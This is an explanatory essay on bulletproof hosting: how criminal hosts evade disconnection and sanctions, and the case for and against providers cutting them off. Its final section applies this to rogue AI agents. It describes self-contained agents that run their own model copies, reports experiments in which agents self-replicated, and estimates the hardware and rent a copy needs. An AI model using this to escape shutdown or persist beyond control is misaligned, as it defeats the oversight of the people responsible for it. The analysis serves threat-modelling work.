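McColo's upstream providers could take the whole company offline because it ran its own network from a single building. Pressure on hosts of that kind grew in the following years, as blocklist operators listed all of a host's addresses at once and other networks became reluctant to connect to it. According to *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, by Alrwais, Liao and colleagues, this pressure drove many bulletproof hosts to become resellers, renting servers from ordinary hosting companies and subletting them to their own customers.

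### Resellers and address brokers

Reselling is an ordinary trade. Large hosting companies offer discounts to firms that rent in bulk, and many web hosts with one or two staff are resellers. The companies that supply bulletproof resellers are often not accomplices, though some are lenient about abuse and others spend little looking for it. Alrwais and colleagues tested two suppliers by applying to become resellers under an invented identity. Both accepted them within days. One checked only that their phone number worked, and the other made a call that was mostly a sales pitch. They rented a server with eight addresses from one company for $79 a month, and a server with 16 addresses from the other for $215.

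When a hosting company passes a block of addresses to a reseller, it can record this in the public registry of internet addresses. Alrwais and colleagues trained a program to recognise blocks that bulletproof resellers used. Over nine months it flagged about 39,000 malicious blocks in 3,200 autonomous systems. In tests, about 1.5 percent of the blocks it flagged were harmless.

Some hosts also split the rest of the business among several companies. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) compares two hosts in the Netherlands that Spamhaus had tracked. One owned its data centre and its machines, and got its addresses directly from RIPE. The other was a shell company that kept its servers in someone else's data centre, bought its connection through that data centre's operator and leased addresses from several brokers (companies that rent out or sell blocks of addresses, which have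 become scarce). When someone complains about a host like the second, each company involved can refer the complaint to the next.

Arnold writes that most of the bulletproof hosts Spamhaus now tracks are of the second type. Owning a data centre has become a liability because moving one is slow and expensive. Hosts that own everything survive mainly where the police are less of a threat, most notably in Russia. A host that leases its addresses can replace them when a broker takes them back, and Spamhaus has seen several hosts move from one broker to the next.

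### Why is it costlier to disconnect a whole network?

Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 servers and a reseller has rented 20 of them to criminals. The company's upstream providers could take those 20 offline by ending its transit, but that would also take the other 9,980 offline. The hosting company can switch off just the 20, but the reseller can then rent 20 more from a competitor.

Blocking even a single address can hurt innocent customers. *Evaluating Hosting Provider Security Through Abuse Data and the Creation of Metrics* (Noroozian, 2020) explains that in shared hosting, several customers use the same server and address. Spamhaus also describes intermediaries that serve many legitimate customers to conceal a few criminal ones. An upstream provider that threatens to disconnect such an intermediary also threatens its legitimate customers.

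### MaxiDed's records

MaxiDed was a bulletproof host legally based in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018, arrested two men and seized servers that held more than seven years of business records. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used these records to study the company.

MaxiDed had no autonomous system and no addresses of its own, so it had no transit that a provider could cut off. It ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants listed servers from ordinary hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse each listing allowed. When a customer bought a server, the merchant rented it from the hosting company. MaxiDed dealt with the customers, handled the payments and kept 20 percent of each sale. Customers did not know the merchants existed.

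The servers came from 394 suppliers. Fifteen of these housed half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, and 57 housed 80 percent. If the top 15 had refused service, it would have inconvenienced the merchants, but they had hundreds of other suppliers. The merchants also offered far more than they could sell. Customers bought only 3,066 of the 14,931 listings that openly allowed abuse.

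Competition among the merchants probably helped to keep prices low:

| Type of listing | Median monthly price, no abuse allowed | Median monthly price, abuse allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated server (one customer has the whole machine) | $95 | $146 |
| Virtual server (several customers share a machine) | $25 | $35 |

The premium was larger for the riskiest listings, which let customers send traffic with forged source addresses, typically to flood a target with data. Their median price was $174, compared with $50 for listings that allowed no abuse.

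MaxiDed had 6,782 paying customers over its lifetime, and 66 percent of them bought at least one server that permitted abuse. It took in $3.4 million but kept only about $280,000 after paying merchants and suppliers, and it still had to cover staff and office costs from that. It lost money in 2017 and 2018, partly because DepFile, a file-sharing site run by the same operators, rented servers through MaxiDed and left about $400,000 unpaid. DepFile was a major hub for child sexual abuse material and made $4.4 million, so MaxiDed may have been more useful to its owners as a source of cheap servers than as a business.

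According to Noroozian and colleagues, suppliers ended about a fifth of the leases on abuse-permitting servers early because of complaints. Customers paid in advance and got no refund, so they bore the loss. Those with the riskiest uses limited their losses by taking short leases, with a median of 31 days, whereas customers with ordinary servers typically took leases of about three months. Suppliers ended 19 percent of the riskiest leases early, and the median loss was six days.

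Six lost days at $174 a month cost about $34. Because this happened to only 19 percent of the leases, the average cost was about $6.50 per lease, or 4 percent of the rent. This is a rough estimate that treats the median loss as the average and leaves out the work of setting up a new server, but it suggests that disconnection was a small expense for MaxiDed's customers.

Registry records would seldom have exposed the arrangement. Noroozian and colleagues checked ten servers at each of 22 reputable suppliers. Only 24 percent of cases had a registry entry showing that the supplier had passed the addresses to someone else, and no entry mentioned MaxiDed. Alrwais and colleagues' method depends on those entries, so it would have missed most of these servers.

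Pressure on payments had worked against sellers of counterfeit software, and it might have worked against MaxiDed in its early years, when most of its revenue came through one service, WebMoney. By 2018 bitcoin had brought in nearly as much. Noroozian and colleagues thought MaxiDed's thin profits were a better target, because even a small rise in costs might have made the business unsustainable. But MaxiDed is only one company, and other hosts may earn more.

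### Stark Industries and the sanctions of 2025

In 2025 governments imposed sanctions on several bulletproof hosts. Supplying money or services to a sanctioned person or company is an offence, so an upstream provider that keeps such a customer risks prosecution. In February the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had leased IP addresses to affiliates of the LockBit ransomware group. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions in May.

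Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, set up Stark in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The EU accused them of enabling Russian state-sponsored cyberattacks and information manipulation. Stark had its own autonomous system and address blocks, so outsiders could follow its moves in registry and routing records. *One Step Ahead* (2025), by the cyber threat research company Recorded Future, covers the months around the sanctions. GreyNoise, which monitors malicious internet traffic, measured when activity shifted from the old network to the new one.

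| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 March | UFO Hosting, a new Russian provider, registers with RIPE |
| 10–13 April | Stark's Russian address blocks begin to move to UFO, most of them on 13 April |
| 8 May | Moldovan media report on a leaked list of planned EU sanctions |
| 13 May | PQ Hosting Plus, a new organisation in the name of Stark's parent company, appears in RIPE's records |
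| 16 May | Recorded Future sees that PQ Hosting Plus now holds Stark's autonomous system, AS44477 |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the Neculiti brothers |
| 29 May | The parent company announces that its business has passed to THE.Hosting, under the Dutch company WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans' new autonomous system, AS209847, appears |
| 25 August | Malicious activity on AS209847 begins to grow |
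| Week of 20 October | Activity on AS44477 falls sharply |
| 10 November | AS44477 is almost unused |

The first address blocks moved in April, 40 days before the sanctions and four weeks before the leak that GreyNoise credits for Stark's head start. Recorded Future thinks Stark may already have expected sanctions by then, but the April transfers may also have had another purpose. The leak very probably prompted the changes in May, since they followed it so closely.

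Stark changed its name but kept one of its two main connections to the internet. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), it had connected through its parent company, PQ Hosting, and through MIRhosting, a provider in the Netherlands that the EU did not sanction. After the sanctions, WorkTitans got its whole connection through MIRhosting. (KrebsOnSecurity reports that the EU did sanction PQ Hosting, but Recorded Future found that the official list mentioned the company without sanctioning it.)

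That left the new network with one upstream provider, fewer than McColo, which had two main ones. MIRhosting alone could have taken WorkTitans offline, but it kept the connection up for about a year.

In 2007 the Russian Business Network (RBN) had new addresses working about a day after it lost the old ones, and in 2008 McColo took four days to get back online. Recorded Future found no significant disruption at Stark, which took until November, almost six months after the sanctions, to move to the new autonomous system. RBN and McColo had to hurry because nobody could reach their servers, but Stark's old network was still working.

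Recorded Future concluded that sanctions would do little to hosts like Stark unless more countries joined in and RIPE's registry intervened. Arnold doubts that taking back addresses would help, because a host can lease more from a broker. Both may be right, but about different hosts. Stark held its own addresses through the registry, so the registry could take them back. Some hosts also value particular addresses. In August 2025, Spamhaus saw a US host buy address blocks that it had previously rented.

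### Aeza and Media Land

The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, another Russian host, on 1 July 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*, officials later accused Aeza of moving its infrastructure through front companies such as Hypercore to avoid the sanctions. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a British company, on 19 November.

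Aeza also still had a European upstream provider. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* (November 2025) lists Aeza among the hosts that got transit and data centre services from the German company aurologic. Aurologic served several other hosts that Recorded Future considered high-risk, so a few carriers may be keeping many such hosts online.

Also on 19 November, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, which is based in St Petersburg, where RBN had operated. The sanctions also covered three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses, according to Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). British and Australian officials said that ransomware groups, including LockBit and Play, had used Media Land's servers. Britain's National Crime Agency's *Prolific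 bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicted that the sanctions would "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan and profit from attacks. Stark's and Aeza's responses to sanctions give some reason to doubt this.

### The Dutch seizure of May 2026

On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the EU sanctioned Stark, Dutch financial investigators arrested Andrey Nesterenko, the founder of MIRhosting, and a second man on suspicion of supplying economic resources to sanctioned entities. The two men controlled WorkTitans, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The investigators searched three businesses and two data centres, and seized more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting told customers that it could not recover the data on their servers.

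The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reviewed data on pro-Russian attacks against Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's November 2025 municipal elections. It reported that the attackers had used WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any other networks. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic that week and had received no complaints before the newspaper's report. It paused its service to WorkTitans while it investigated.

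Nesterenko denied helping anyone evade sanctions and said that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. By June 2026, no court had convicted him or MIRhosting of any offence, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026).

### What does official guidance ask of network operators?

CISA and its partner agencies published guidance on bulletproof hosting on the day of the Media Land sanctions. They do not recommend simply blocking every autonomous system in which a bulletproof host appears. Such a block can cut off legitimate traffic because the host often occupies only a small part of each network. It may also fail because a host can get a new autonomous system number in two to five business days and move its addresses there.

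The agencies instead ask internet providers and other organisations to keep a list of addresses and networks they are highly confident are malicious. For each entry, they should weigh the likely harm to legitimate traffic, then decide whether to filter one address, a range or a whole autonomous system. They should record their reasons, review the list regularly and give people a quick way to challenge a block. Internet providers should also tell their customers about the filters and consider letting them opt out.

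Arnold is more willing to block whole autonomous systems, and recommends using a Spamhaus list of networks that criminals run. The two recommendations are compatible if operators use that list to block only networks with few or no innocent customers. A reseller's servers at an ordinary hosting company need a narrower filter.

The guidance for companies that sell connections or servers emphasizes checks on new customers. A provider might ask for proof of identity and company records, and make a one-cent payment to confirm the customer's bank details. Such checks would have made it harder for Alrwais and colleagues to rent servers under an invented name.

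The agencies also want internet providers to agree on a shared code of conduct and write it into their contracts and peering arrangements. They suggest that providers block all the malicious address ranges in an autonomous system for a fixed period, such as 90 days. The providers would then ask the network's operator, or its upstream provider, to confirm that the abusive customers had gone. If nothing had changed, they would block the ranges again. If many providers blocked the same addresses, the host would lose much of its reach even if its upstream provider refused to act.

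The guidance is voluntary, and one of its stated aims is to push criminals towards legitimate providers that respond to complaints and police requests. But MaxiDed's customers were already using servers at legitimate providers, and about four-fifths of their leases on abuse-permitting servers were not cut short. Driving criminals out of bulletproof networks will help only if legitimate providers find and remove them faster.

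### What does disconnection still achieve?

Each forced move costs a host money. MaxiDed passed most of this cost to merchants and customers, but its own margins were too thin to absorb much more. A host that owns buildings and equipment has more to lose. After a police raid in 2020, one long-running Dutch host largely removed malware, phishing sites and botnet controllers from its network, according to Arnold, and has since mostly hosted pirated films and similar material.

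A hosting company can also lose customers when it moves. GreyNoise had seen 35 VPN services, which hide their users' IP addresses, on Stark's old network. By November 2025, eleven had not appeared on the new one, though nine others had. The 2026 seizure probably did more damage, because customers without their own backups lost their data as well as their connection.

The delay caused by disconnection may be very short. MaxiDed's riskiest customers could replace a server cheaply, and Stark moved without any visible interruption. Delay matters more when a customer depends on one particular server or address, as Rustock's operators did in 2008.

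Moving also leaves evidence. Recorded Future traced the registry entries for PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans to one email address, which it attributed to a known Russian network operator. The new names made Stark's successor harder to recognise at first, but the transfers linked companies that had looked separate. They also gave Dutch investigators a possible sanctions offence to pursue against people and servers within their jurisdiction.

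## On what evidence and authority should a provider cut off a customer?

Upstream providers disconnected Atrivo and McColo without an order from the police or a court. According to Computerworld's *McColo takedown*, they acted on information from security researchers. Their authority came from their contracts. A transit seller's acceptable use policy lists what customers may not do with the service, and the seller can drop a customer who breaks it. After Evron (2008) forwarded *Major Source of Online Scams and Spams Knocked Offline* to the network operators' mailing list, Ferguson told doubters that McColo's providers were "completely within their rights" if they felt it had broken its terms.

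The providers could have used those rights much earlier, since Spamhaus had been warning about both hosts for years.

### Why did the providers wait?

A transit provider earns money from a criminal host and bears very little of the damage. Suppose a host pays its provider $10,000 a month, and spam from the host's customers costs a thousand networks, including the provider's, $200 a month each, or $200,000 in total. If the provider drops the host, it loses $10,000 a month in revenue and saves $200. If a competitor then takes the host on, the provider has lost the revenue and the spam continues.

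Providers had plenty of competitors. Paul Wall, who had campaigned against Atrivo, told its owner, Emil Kacperski, that "dozens of vendors" in one San Francisco building would want his business if he had really removed the criminals. When McColo came back online through Telia, another operator in Künzler's thread joked that the sale had just met a West Coast salesman's quota for 2008.

Even a provider that wanted to cut off a customer could meet resistance from its own staff. Wall (2008), in *Atrivo Update*, said that all of Atrivo's providers were working on dropping it under their use policies, but that "sales and contractual pushback" could slow this. In *Renesys Blog Article* (2008), a thread on the same list, an operator said that carriers' managers wanted to avoid bad publicity, extra support calls and lost customers. Blocking an abusive network can cause all three if lawful sites share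 its addresses, so employees who wanted to block one rarely had their managers' support.

Publicity influenced providers' decisions to cut off customers. Evron (2008), in *InterCage, Inc. (NOT Atrivo)*, wrote that the only emergency over Atrivo was "a PR emergency for the transit providers". Computerworld's *Spam is silenced, but where are the feds?* concluded that Krebs and the researchers had "essentially shamed" McColo's providers into acting. A reader commenting on Schneier (2008), *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm*, was harsher, saying that the providers had known for years and acted only when they were about to be embarrassed.

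Hurricane Electric said nobody had shown it the overall picture of McColo's activity before, but a company has little reason to gather such evidence against a customer it profits from. Outside pressure, such as Spamhaus's blocklisting of Pacific Internet Exchange, can give it one.

### Atrivo's complaint

After Pacific disconnected Atrivo, Kacperski wrote to the operators' list that everything had been going well, with no complaints for a few weeks. He suspected the carrier NTT had put "lots of pressure" on Pacific. When he contacted NTT's security staff, they told him their contract was with Pacific. He said he felt sorry for his customers, and another list member, James Thomas, wrote that many of them were loyal and legitimate.

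Kacperski also suspected Spamhaus, and he may have been right about both. Four days earlier, Wall had praised NTT and AboveNet for "going the extra mile" against Atrivo. If NTT did force the decision, Atrivo was disconnected by a company that had no contract with it and owed it no explanation. Atrivo could complain to Pacific, but Pacific may have had little choice, and a host with a good defence would have been in the same position.

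Some people doubted that the legitimate customers existed. Foo (2008), in *YAY! Re*, asked Kacperski whether he had taken a cut from customers who stole identities, "or just the hosting fees". The answer would roughly distinguish a criminal host from a careless one, but outsiders had no way to find it out.

### How can a criminal host be told from a careless one?

FIRE, the system that Stone-Gross and colleagues built to find rogue networks, used the time that malicious servers stayed online as a substitute for proof of intent. They tracked three kinds of address:

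| Type of server | Addresses found | Monitored since | Minimum time online to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet control servers | 1,269 | May 2008 | 4 days |
| Servers that install malware through a visitor's browser | 1,161 | August 2008 | None |
| Phishing pages (imitations of banks and other trusted sites) | 12,149 | July 2008 | 3 days |

The researchers found the control servers by running malware on test machines, then connected to each one regularly to see whether it was still working. They checked the other two kinds of server once a day.

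The minimum times exclude hacked machines whose owners soon clean them up. When Stone-Gross and colleagues tried lower limits for phishing pages and control servers, the ranking of networks changed a great deal, but it stabilized with limits above three or four days. The malware servers needed no limit because FIRE already ignored hacked websites that only passed visitors on to another machine. The machines behind those websites took effort to set up, and criminals usually kept them with hosts that were unlikely to remove them. Ninety-two of these machines stayed online for more than 60 days.

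FIRE then gave each autonomous system a score:

M = 2^(−s/4) × (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

The three n's are the numbers of malicious addresses of each kind, and s is the size of the network in blocks of 4,096 addresses. The first factor halves the score for every four blocks, because a large network will contain more malicious addresses by chance. A network with four blocks and 40 malicious addresses scores 20. One with 16 blocks and 160 malicious addresses has the same proportion but scores only 10. The formula gives large hosts lower scores, so a bulletproof reseller inside one could easily escape notice.

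On 1 June 2009, 417 autonomous systems had at least one address that counted toward their score. GigeNET, an American host with many botnet control servers, ranked first with a score of 42.4. The top ten also included two large commercial hosting companies, LeaseWeb (13.0) and OVH (10.6).

Stone-Gross and colleagues had no list of proven criminal hosts to test the ranking against. They found each of the top ten in at least one outside source, such as Shadowserver's botnet figures or security blogs. But those sources mostly recorded abuse too, and abuse alone doesn't show what a host's owners know. The researchers accepted that a high-scoring network might only be very negligent.

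A dishonest host could also avoid the minimum times by moving a customer between addresses, because FIRE timed each address separately. A phishing page that changed address every two days would never have counted. McColo was known for moving suspect sites around its network.

Whether the host intended to help criminals matters less to a transit seller than to a prosecutor, because a customer can break a use policy without that intent. The seller needs to know that the abuse happened, that the host heard about it and that it continued afterward. A high FIRE score is a good reason to start asking the host questions. Dated complaints about particular servers, with a record of what the host did about each, are much better grounds for disconnection. If a server disappears after a complaint and comes back at another of the host's addresses, carelessness is no longer a good explanation.

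### The case for acting without a court

Police work is slow. Nick Newman of the National White Collar Crime Center, an American organisation that supports police forces, told the operators' list about a state police agency where two people did nearly all the computer forensics and each computer took about six months. He imagined police seizing hundreds of terabytes from a criminal host and convicting one manager five years later, while the business carried on from backups. Transit providers could shut down the same host in days. Newman was right about the delay, but he overstated the advantage of disconnection, because a host's customers can move even if the host closes.

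The law was also uncertain. A federal law enforcement source told Computerworld that a warrant for hundreds of servers was "very difficult" to get. The suspects behind McColo probably lived in Russia and eastern Europe, so a trial would have required extradition. Prosecutors had rarely tested whether a hosting company could be guilty of helping its customers' crimes, and hosts could plausibly deny knowing about them. The one precedent was from February 2004, when the FBI shut down a small Ohio provider known as FooNet and seized nearly 300 servers. Richard Cox of Spamhaus thought a repeat unlikely, because FooNet had been exceptionally brazen.

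Hurricane Electric avoided these difficulties because it only had to switch off a connection in California. Official action did not always achieve more. In October 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it had shut down HerbalKing, a network it linked to as much as a third of all junk email. Researchers said spam was as bad as before within a week.

### What are the objections?

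Many of the objections concern the lack of a hearing. Michael Dillon of the British carrier BT explained that people were calling the action against Atrivo vigilantism because the community had not appointed those responsible and could not hold them to account. Frank Bulk replied that critics were confusing contract enforcement with law enforcement, and that the providers seemed only to have followed their contracts. Hennigan (2008), in the same discussion, compared McColo to a drug dealer whom a bouncer throws out of a bar. A critic replying to Techdirt's *Do We Really Want An Internet Run By Lynch Mobs?* (2008) accepted that McColo had broken its terms, but wrote that the providers had not enforced their contracts responsibly because they had acted only under outside pressure.

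Bulk was probably right about the law. But a contract only determines whether a provider may disconnect a customer, not whether the accusation is true. A small host could also go out of business long before a court ruled on a breach of contract. The evidence against McColo was strong, but the same procedure would have worked against a host with a much better defense.

Maxim Weinstein, who managed an anti-malware group, praised the researchers but asked what had happened to innocent users when their sites suddenly became unavailable. Nobody seems to have counted these users at either host. Earl Zmijewski of Renesys, which monitored internet routes, suggested in CircleID's *Internet Vigilantism* that anyone convinced Atrivo was up to no good could block its addresses instead. This would have harmed lawful customers less, but each filter would have protected only the network that used it.

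Disconnection can also disrupt a police investigation. Kee Hinckley asked what would happen if the FBI had been investigating McColo and had now lost its target. He wanted a coordinated operation that cut the connections and arrested the people simultaneously. Ferguson told him not to assume what he didn't know, and another operator said that the police had repeatedly received such evidence. Even so, two weeks after the disconnection nobody had secured the equipment in McColo's data centre, and McColo had sent large amounts of data to Russia during its few hours back online.

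Techdirt added that a disconnected criminal could move to a country with weaker laws. This objection is weaker for McColo, because the people behind it were already out of reach and only their servers were in the United States. But those servers were useful evidence, and their replacements might be in Russia too.

### The court route: Pricewert

In 2009 the FTC showed that a government agency could move quickly against a hosting company. Pricewert traded as 3FN and kept its servers in three data centres in San Jose. The FTC acted within weeks of receiving information about the company, according to a Financial Times report reposted in *FTC's 'speedy' action against Pricewert* (Farber, 2009). It had never before sued an internet provider of this kind and shut it down at once.

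The FTC brought a civil case, so it did not have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge found "good cause to believe" that Pricewert was breaking consumer protection law and that the FTC would probably win (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*, 2009). He issued the order without warning Pricewert because the company worked through shell companies, had ignored requests to stop, and would probably move its malicious software or alert its customers.

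The data centres had to disconnect Pricewert's servers, secure the area around them and cancel its staff's access. Upstream providers had to cut its connection and suspend its addresses. Both had to keep their records and tell Pricewert nothing.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2009 | Judge Ronald Whyte orders the disconnection |
| 5 June 2009 | After hearing from Pricewert's customers, he tells the FTC to propose a way to help them |
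| 15 June 2009 | He extends the disconnection and appoints a receiver to return lawful customers' data |
| 30 July 2009 | The court clerk records that Pricewert has not answered the complaint |
| 20 January 2010 | The judge declines to award the $2.16 million the FTC wants without better evidence |
| 8 April 2010 | He makes the ban permanent and orders Pricewert to pay $1.08 million |

Like McColo, Pricewert got no hearing before it was disconnected. But a judge had examined the evidence, and customers harmed by his order could write to him. More than 20 did so in the first two weeks, according to the court's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009). The judge feared that others had been unable to, perhaps because of language barriers. To get their data back, customers had to pay for the copying and certify that the data was lawfully theirs, that they had no other copy and that they knew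 of nothing harmful in it.

The receiver got 59 claims. The judge noted in *Federal Trade Commission v. Pricewert LLC et al* (2010) that by January 2010 only three claimants still seemed to be without their data. Two of them had not put up security for the costs. The third, Tsuren LLC, had said it was losing thousands of dollars a day. Tsuren and another customer tried to sue the FTC and its lawyers for unlawfully seizing their property. The judge would not let them join the case as parties, but he allowed them to advise him. The final *Order Appointing Liquidating Receiver and Entering Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2010) put Tsuren second in line for Pricewert's remaining money, behind the FTC.

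These 59 claims are the best available indication of how many lawful customers a host like this may have, though they are probably an undercount because customers with their own backups had no reason to apply. For customers without backups, the court's order was at first harsher than a private disconnection because it locked everyone out of Pricewert's servers until the receiver arrived. After McColo was disconnected, its staff could still reach its servers and could have copied a customer's files.

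The effect on spam was brief. Pricewert had hosted most or all of the Cutwail botnet's control servers. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009) recorded an immediate collapse in Cutwail's spam, but a week later the newer version of the botnet was sending about a quarter of its former volume. According to InternetNews' *Botnet Blight*, MessageLabs saw Cutwail recover within hours and thought spammers had learned from McColo's shutdown to keep backup control servers. In SC Media's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam*, Marshal8e6 said total spam fell by 15 percent and returned to normal about a week later. Google measured a fall of 30 percent.

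Neither a court order nor a private disconnection could stop Cutwail's operators from using servers elsewhere. The court process preserved evidence better and gave lawful customers a way to recover their data. Private providers could do some of this by keeping records and giving customers time to collect their files. Documented complaints and a contract seem sufficient grounds to cut off a single control server. Before taking a whole host offline, a provider should have an independent check on the evidence and a plan for the host's lawful customers.

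### Hurricane Electric and Kiwi Farms

Fifteen years after it cut off McColo, Hurricane Electric acted against Kiwi Farms, a web forum whose users organise harassment, often of transgender people. Users have published victims' home addresses and government ID numbers, and *Reverse engineering hate* (Fong-Jones, 2023) counts three documented suicides among the victims. The security company Cloudflare dropped the forum in September 2022 after a public campaign, and other companies followed.

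In 2023 Hurricane Electric began refusing traffic for an address block that led to the forum Kiwi Farms, with which it had no contract. Its customer was Crunchbits, which supplied another host, IncogNET, and the forum was further down the chain. Hurricane Electric argued that its use policy required customers to police their own customers. According to LowEndBox, a site about cheap hosting, IncogNET said that neither it nor Crunchbits had received a complaint beforehand. IncogNET complained to the attorney general of Washington State.

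The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the forum despicable but said Hurricane Electric was wrong to block it. EFF argued that a carrier so far from the speaker knows too little to judge what people say, that users may have no alternative if a large carrier blocks a site, and that blocking removes lawful speech along with the unlawful. Above all, EFF expected one block to lead to more. A state that bans abortion might press a carrier to block a site that raises money for abortions, and the carrier would find it hard to refuse if it had already blocked Kiwi Farms. EFF wanted the police and courts to pursue the people responsible instead.

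LowEndBox called this position fair but unrealistic. The owner refused to moderate the forum, and the companies closer to it than Hurricane Electric, IncogNET and Crunchbits, would not act, so the complaint went to Hurricane Electric. Complaints about McColo reached its upstream providers in much the same way. But a host that rejects a complaint about speech may be protecting a lawful customer.

EFF's point about alternatives was weaker in this case, because EFF acknowledged that two copies of Kiwi Farms were still online. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) found the forum still running in November 2025, on a day when a Cloudflare failure disrupted X and ChatGPT. EFF later withdrew its description of Cloudflare's 2022 decision as an infrastructure decision, because most sites can manage without such a service. The prediction that blocks would spread is harder to judge. Hurricane Electric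 disconnected a botnet host and later blocked a forum, but nothing shows that the first decision led to the second.

The objection about context applies much less to botnets. A researcher can run a bot, see which server sends it commands and show the result to anyone who doubts it, without judging what anyone has said. Carriers could therefore limit themselves to abuse they can verify this way and leave disputes about speech to the courts.

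Since 2025 governments have made some of these decisions for carriers by imposing sanctions, and the Dutch arrests of May 2026 suggest that a provider who ignores sanctions may face prosecution. Providers still decide whether to cut off other criminal hosts. CISA and its partners recommend a quick way to challenge a block, which would have given Atrivo's customers somewhere to complain. But their guidance is voluntary and deals with cybercrime, so a carrier that receives a complaint about a forum like Kiwi Farms must still decide for itself.

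## What would a rogue AI agent lose if providers refused it, and where else could it run?

An AI agent uses an AI model to carry out a task, for example by writing code or running commands on a computer. It has two main parts, the model and a harness. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, with software to run it. The harness is a much smaller program that sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. A rogue AI agent is one that acts on computers outside the control of those responsible for it, whether or not it aims to persist. A company that refuses to serve such an agent may take away the model, the harness or both, depending on where each runs.

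### Agents with and without their own model

An agent built on a closed model normally runs only its harness, while the developer's servers run the model. Whenever the agent has to decide what to do next, the harness sends a request to those servers and gets an answer back. We call this a dependent agent. If the developer closes the agent's account, the harness keeps running but gets no more answers, like a Srizbi bot that could not reach McColo.

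The developer has more power over a dependent agent than McColo's upstream providers had over a bot. Srizbi's operators could install their control software on a new server in Estonia, but only the developer and its partners hold a closed model's weights. MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that OpenAI withdrew an internal model from its own researchers after a security incident. The harness could switch to another company's model if it had an account with that company. That model would receive the same instructions and notes, but it might be less capable or refuse the task.

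A self-contained agent runs its own copy of a model, which the developer cannot switch off. The model is most likely to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, though a thief or an agent might also steal a closed one. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents copied models from one machine to another, and a copy depended on nothing outside its own machine once the files had arrived. A few of the agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site that distributes open-weight models. The site could refuse such downloads, but a running copy can also pass on its own files.

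A dependent agent can set up a self-contained one. The Claude and GPT models in these experiments could not reach their own weights, so the researchers gave them the files of Qwen, an open-weight model, to install. If the developer had then withdrawn Claude, the Qwen agent it had installed would have kept running.

| What it needs | Botnet | Dependent agent | Self-contained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
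| Processors | Infected home computers and a few ordinary servers | Any small computer for the harness, the developer's chips for the model | Chips that can hold the whole model, for every copy |
| Source of decisions | Command-and-control servers | The developer's servers | Its own copy of the model |
| Accounts and payment | Cheap hosting and domain names | An account with the developer, perhaps a rented server | A rental account, unless it uses hijacked or privately owned machines |
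| Network | Occasional contact with a control server | Constant contact with the developer | Needed only to copy itself or act on other computers |

When McColo lost its connections, hundreds of thousands of bots stopped receiving commands. Disconnecting one self-contained agent stops only that agent, because it does not control the other copies. But every copy needs expensive hardware, whereas a bot could run on almost any home computer.

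### How much hardware does a copy need?

Memory is the main constraint. To work at a useful speed, the chips that run a model have to hold all its parameters at once. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but makes the numbers less precise. The memory needed in gigabytes (GB) is:

memory = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 500 GB of memory. The H100, a chip that many data centres use for AI, has 80 GB, so the model needs at least seven of them. At 8 bits it needs 1,000 GB, or at least thirteen chips. These are minimums because the model also needs working memory for the text it has processed so far. At 4 bits, seven chips leave 60 GB for this working memory.

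Real models come close to these figures. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). Local AI Master gives its size as about 520 GB at 4 bits, which still fits on seven chips, and about 2,000 GB at 16 bits, which would need 25 chips.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes its larger successor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each. By the formula, it needs 1,400 GB of memory, or 18 chips. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each word or piece of a word, which reduces computation, but all 2.8 trillion must stay in memory because the next word may need different ones. Newer chips have more memory, and AMD describes splitting K3 across eight of its own.

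Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, is at the other end of the range. It has 27 billion parameters and needs 13.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter or 27 GB at 8 bits. Either version fits on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, runs the model on a laptop.

Air and colleagues put the price of two rented H100s at $5 to $8 an hour and that of one A100, an older chip that can also have 80 GB, at $1 to $2. At those prices a 30-day month would cost roughly:

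| Model at 4 bits | Memory | Chips | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | One A100 | $700–1,400 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 500 GB | Seven H100s | $13,000–20,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s | $32,000–52,000 |

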